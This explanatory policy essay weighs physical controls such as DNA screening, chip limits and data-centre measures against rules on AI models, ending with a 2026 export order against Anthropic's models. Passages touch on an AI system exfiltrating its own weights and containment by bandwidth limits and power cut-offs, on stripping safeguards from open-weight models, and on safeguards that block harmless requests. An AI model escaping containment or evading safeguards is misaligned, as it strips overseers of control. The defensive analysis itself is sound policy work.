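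Governments have to close gaps faster than people can find new ones. Methamphetamine prices recovered in four months, while Congress took years to pass each new law. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, because a government could quickly turn it into a weapon. BIS took about a year to restrict the A800 and H800 AI chips after Nvidia designed them to fit the first rules. DNA screening could adapt much faster, because developers can update their software as soon as researchers find a weakness.

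## Can physical controls replace rules on AI models?

Some people want governments to regulate DNA, laboratories and other physical things instead of AI models. Their case is strongest for engineered pathogens and weakest for dangers that begin inside an AI company, because the company already has the chips and the building.

### The case for replacement

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argued in *AI Biorisk* early in 2024 that software is a form of knowledge, which spreads in ways that governments can't easily stop. Honest companies would obey a safety standard for AI models, but someone planning a biological attack would ignore it and download a model. To stop that person, a government would have to remove open-weight models from the internet, along with many scientific datasets and the free software that people use to train models. Ball thought this would take something like China's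 national internet filter.

Ball cited CodonBERT, which designs mRNA sequences, as an example of how little computing power some biological models need. Its developers used four modest Nvidia chips, and he estimated that renting the computing power to train it would cost about $1,000. No practical compute threshold would cover a model that needs so little. Laboratory equipment is easier to regulate strictly without restricting what people can read or write. Ball proposed export controls on DNA synthesis machines, compulsory synthesis screening, and know-your-customer checks at data centres and automated laboratories.

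He also objected to model rules on free speech grounds. State schools can choose which biology textbooks to use, but banning everyone from publishing unapproved textbooks is very different. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is much less clear whether the same protection covers a model's weights, which nobody writes or reads.

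The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model often lacks the information to distinguish good users from bad ones. This problem would remain even if everyone obeyed the rules. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to a malicious website. The model writes the message without access to the website, so it could reliably avoid helping attackers only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, a student or drug developer would ask most of the biology questions that an attacker would.

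Stricter safeguards tend to block more harmless requests. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users found the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where an attacker uses a model's output, such as in software that scans incoming email.

Physical controls also work whichever model the attacker chooses, because a DNA company sees the same order either way.

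### How far the supporters would go

Most of these writers still want some rules for AI companies. By July 2025 Ball was arguing for laws that cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so he now has a commercial interest in the question.

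Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce some material that is harmful whatever the user intends, such as sexual images of children. They also see an advantage in closed models, because the company can review hundreds of requests from one account, which gives it far more evidence of the user's purpose than a single request does. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong at the model level, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

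Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse, to become central. They still include alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, as one part of a broad set of defences.

Open weights are the hardest case for relying on physical controls alone. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so rules that apply after release are nearly useless and rules that apply before it matter more. A forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, warns that open models could undermine most defences that depend on safeguards inside closed ones. Someone could therefore consistently prefer physical controls in general and still demand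 stricter tests before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model as an online service.

Tests required by one country wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models within weeks of a similar release by a competitor, without presenting comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes combining openness with monitoring and public preparation for misuse. Those measures would still help when a foreign developer skips the tests.

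### Koonin's ranking of what inspectors can detect

Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, doubts that governments can control AI development by either route. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, ranks three technologies by how easily outsiders can detect dangerous work:

- **Nuclear weapons** are the easiest, because they require large plants and rare materials, and a test shakes the ground.
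- **Biological weapons** are in the middle. A laboratory can be small, but a DNA company may notice a dangerous order, and a government that plans an attack may first vaccinate its own people.
- **AI** is the hardest. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished weights.

AI has some physical chokepoints, because a few companies control the supply of the best chips and the largest data centres are very hard to hide. Regulators can use these facts to narrow down who could be training the largest models and where. But they can't use them to show that a model is dangerous, and inspectors can't see a model's purpose from outside a building.

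For someone who wants to develop capable AI, Koonin writes, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". His example is a model with 70 billion parameters. Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a model like this from its size and the amount of text it learns from, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 760 H100s, the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access, would need about eight months to do this. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost nearly $9 million. A cloud company would notice a customer that size, but it might not know what the customer was training.

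Koonin's description is much more accurate for someone who adapts an existing model, since retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards can cost very little. The description will also become more accurate for new models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a model as capable as that one would cost about $1.5 million to train after one year and $250,000 after two. In his ranking, AI therefore belongs below biology for small models and copies, but probably above it for the largest training runs.

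Koonin's other two objections are political. The first is that countries tend to abandon agreements that come to work against their interests, and AI offers military advantages that a government would be very reluctant to give up. The second is that AI has many more peaceful uses than nuclear weapons do, so doctors, farmers and software developers would oppose a long halt. Both objections apply at least as much to an international cap on chips as to a treaty on models, so neither is a reason to replace the treaty with a cap.

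He also doubts that governments can supervise AI companies as they do banks. A bank can't operate without a charter and access to the central bank, while an AI company could move abroad or publish its weights. But moving abroad would be harder if the United States required licences to export chips, because the company would need tens of thousands of them to train its models there. The physical control would then help to enforce a rule on developers.

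Koonin's proposals combine physical controls with rules on AI models. He would require AI companies in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body, but he opposes making companies wait for approval before a release. He also wants stronger infrastructure defences and narrow international agreements, with DNA screening as a template.

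### Six harms compared

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) argues that the hard question in AI policy is where a risk attaches and whether a proposed rule targets that point. The answer varies widely by harm.

| Harm | Physical control, and when it acts | What only a rule on models or developers could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Synthesis screening, permits and laboratory checks, before the attacker has the material | Advice to a trained person who already has access, and the release of risky biological models |
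| Cyberattack | Separated networks, manual fallback and interlocks, during the attack | Hosted models that attackers use, and early access for defenders |
| Fraud | Limits on machines that send texts in bulk, before the message arrives | Voice-cloning services that don't check for consent |
| Mass persuasion | Almost none | Monitoring of accounts that run campaigns, and labels on AI output |
| Misuse inside an AI company | Independent records of data-centre use, during the misuse | Secret internal uses of unreleased models |
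| Loss of control over an AI system | Limits on chips before training, and power cut-offs afterwards | Tests of the system's behaviour, and monitoring while it works |

For engineered pathogens, physical controls should come first, because an attacker needs physical materials to make one. But they do little to stop a biologist who already works with a dangerous organism and wants an AI model's help to modify it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, a group that represents leading AI companies, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biological models throughout an experiment, from planning it to running it on automated equipment. A rule could require developers to assess such a combination of agents and models before they release it.

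Two imperfect controls can also stop more people than one. If 80% of companies screen orders and those companies catch 90% of the dangerous ones, a buyer who doesn't know which companies screen has a 28% chance of getting a single dangerous order through. If safeguards on models also stop half of the people who need an AI's help, only 14% of those people would get past both controls. The safeguards add no protection against anyone who can use an open-weight model instead, which is another reason for stricter tests before a company releases one. Chatham House similarly argues for layering controls aimed at foreign governments, proposing compute thresholds, limits on who can run which queries, and checks on cloud customers.

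Defences at the target matter most against cyberattacks, but the company that hosts a model may be the first to detect an attack. Anthropic discovered the Chinese campaign it disclosed in November 2025 by monitoring its own service, then banned the accounts and warned the victims. A power company would have seen only the attack on its own network. Developers can also give defenders a new model before everyone else, an advantage that controls on pumps or switches can't provide.

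Physical controls do less against fraud. In September 2025 the US Secret Service seized more than 300 machines around New York that together held about 100,000 SIM cards. Such equipment can send huge numbers of texts and hide where they come from, so restricting it could make bulk scams more expensive, but it wouldn't prevent a scam that relies on a single convincing fake. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated versions of colleagues. The obvious remedy, a company or bank rule that someone must confirm large payments by calling a known number, is neither a physical control nor a rule on AI models.

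Chip controls barely affect mass persuasion either. If one server with eight chips can write 5,000 words a second, it could produce more than four million 100-word messages a day. Rules on models are also weak here, because a campaign doesn't need lies. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading social media posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to make people hesitate over vaccines. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise real news for such a campaign. Social media companies are better placed to act because they can see thousands of accounts posting together.

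### Dangers inside AI companies

Controls on buying chips would come too late to stop an executive from misusing an AI company's best model, because the executive would already have the weights and a data centre to run it in. The company might, for example, use the model to break into a competitor's network or train a product to secretly favour its owners' interests. The controls could make this danger worse, because scarce chips leave fewer people in control of the most powerful AI.

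If a government delays a model's public release but lets the company keep using it internally, the gap grows between what insiders and everyone else can do. A good rule would therefore cover internal use too. Data-centre logs might help investigators, but a company that owns its data centres also controls the logs. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments protect employees of leading AI companies who report dangers to the authorities. An employee may be the only person who both knows about misuse and is willing to reveal it.

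Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Much of the case for replacing rules on AI models with physical controls doesn't address this danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay is mainly about misuse, and DNA customer screening is meant to catch human customers with bad intentions.

Physical measures can help to contain such a system. A company can cut the power to its own data centre. It can also limit how fast data leaves the building, which makes the weights harder to steal, whether the thief is a person or the AI itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take:

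8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

Copying about one terabyte of model weights takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months if the connection is limited to one megabit per second. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. Cutting the power to a model works only if someone notices the problem in time and no copy is running elsewhere.

Physical controls alone could deal with the risk of losing control of AI only if they stopped companies from building dangerous systems. MIRI's draft treaty comes closest to this, but even it would also restrict research on algorithms. Any government that lets companies build more capable AI needs some way to know how those systems behave, which requires rules for developers.

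Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that rules on AI models should start with transparency, because governments don't yet know enough to write detailed safety requirements. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is too slow for someone who expects extremely powerful AI within a year or two. That criticism is fair if Amodei's forecast is right, but a badly designed testing requirement could take years to repeal.

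### What laws on models require now

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both focus on transparency, and neither requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's law imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

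The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. However, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, lawmakers designed the act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models.

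It is also unclear whether the EU rules cover specialised biological models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examined a leading model for designing proteins. Its developer used about 10²⁴ operations to train it, a tenth of the EU threshold. Qureshi and colleagues found the act's wording ambiguous, but concluded that it would be desirable to require developers of such models to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

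The American federal government relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a scheme for AI companies to share models with federal evaluators. According to Koonin, the order expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing.

These laws already depend on a physical measure, because they cover models or companies according to the number of operations a developer uses. They therefore have the same weakness as other compute thresholds, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering large developers whatever the size of each model. This would avoid much of the problem, though it might miss a small company with a dangerous model.

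### Export controls on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control weights the same way as chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. The requirement covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker. In the rule, the administration also warned American cloud companies to be careful about training a large model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

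The control on model weights would have done little about the weights that are hardest to contain, because it excluded open-weight models. For closed models, it mainly gave companies a legal reason to keep their most valuable files from foreign competitors, which they already wanted to do. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. That month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission also removed the control on weights.

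### The order against Anthropic's models

By then, the Trump administration had used export powers on AI models much more drastically. On June 12, 2026, ten days after the executive order on voluntary sharing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

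Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that another American company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The officials feared that people could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger, saying that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

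Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26 the government let selected partners use Mythos 5, including some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to the broadcaster DW. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

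The episode shows that speed is one advantage of controlling a hosted model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the same day that it was shutting off access for hundreds of millions of people. No government could recall that number of chips in a month, and none could recall an open-weight model at all. The episode also shows that export law is poorly suited to controlling hosted models, because an AI company may not know the nationality of a person typing into a chatbot, while customs officers can tell which country a crate is going to.

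The legal basis was new as well. The department relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies and partly on rules about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown says the department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item. The department also treated online access to a model as an export, although BIS had advised for years that using software through the cloud was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

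Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private orders to one company at a time. This is a serious problem for proposals to replace rules on models with physical controls. A government that thinks a model is dangerous will probably try to stop it whether or not a suitable law exists, and controls on DNA or power stations give it no way to do so. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts.
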